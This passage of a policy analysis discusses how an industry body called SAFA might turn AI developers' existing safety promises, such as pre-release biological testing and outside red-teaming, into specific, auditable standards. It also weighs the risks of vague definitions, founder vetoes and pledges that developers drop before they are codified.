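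### Turning old promises into tests

According to Prothom Alo, the companies plan to have SAFA turn their existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. This could raise safety standards even without new promises, because companies don't always do what they have promised, and a requirement raises standards if it demands more than they do in practice.

Suppose developers A, B and C have each promised four weeks of biological testing before a major release. A tests for four weeks, B for three and C for two, and no outsider knows this. A standard could repeat the promise word for word and, if auditors checked the dates, still level B and C up to A's four weeks. If A had also been stopping after three weeks, the same standard would raise the best current practice too.

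Checking could close gaps between what developers promise and what they do. The record of the White House commitments suggests that such gaps exist, for example in publishing safety evaluations. Checking would also reassure developers who already keep their promises that their rivals do too.

Most actual promises are much vaguer than four weeks, however, so somebody has to choose the number. The companies promised the White House that outside experts would red-team their models. SAFA could define this as two experts for a day or three organisations for a month, and either would fit the wording. If each founder can veto the definition, the standard may require only what the least thorough founder already does. A company unsure how regulators would read its old promise might even welcome a lenient definition, because it could then prove that it had complied.

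Developers can also drop promises before SAFA codifies them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so standards based on the founders' current commitments would omit it. SAFA could show such changes by starting from the promises of 2023 and 2024 and publishing the original wording beside each new requirement, along with what each founder was doing at the time. Readers could then see whether "sufficient time" for an assessment had become one week or four.
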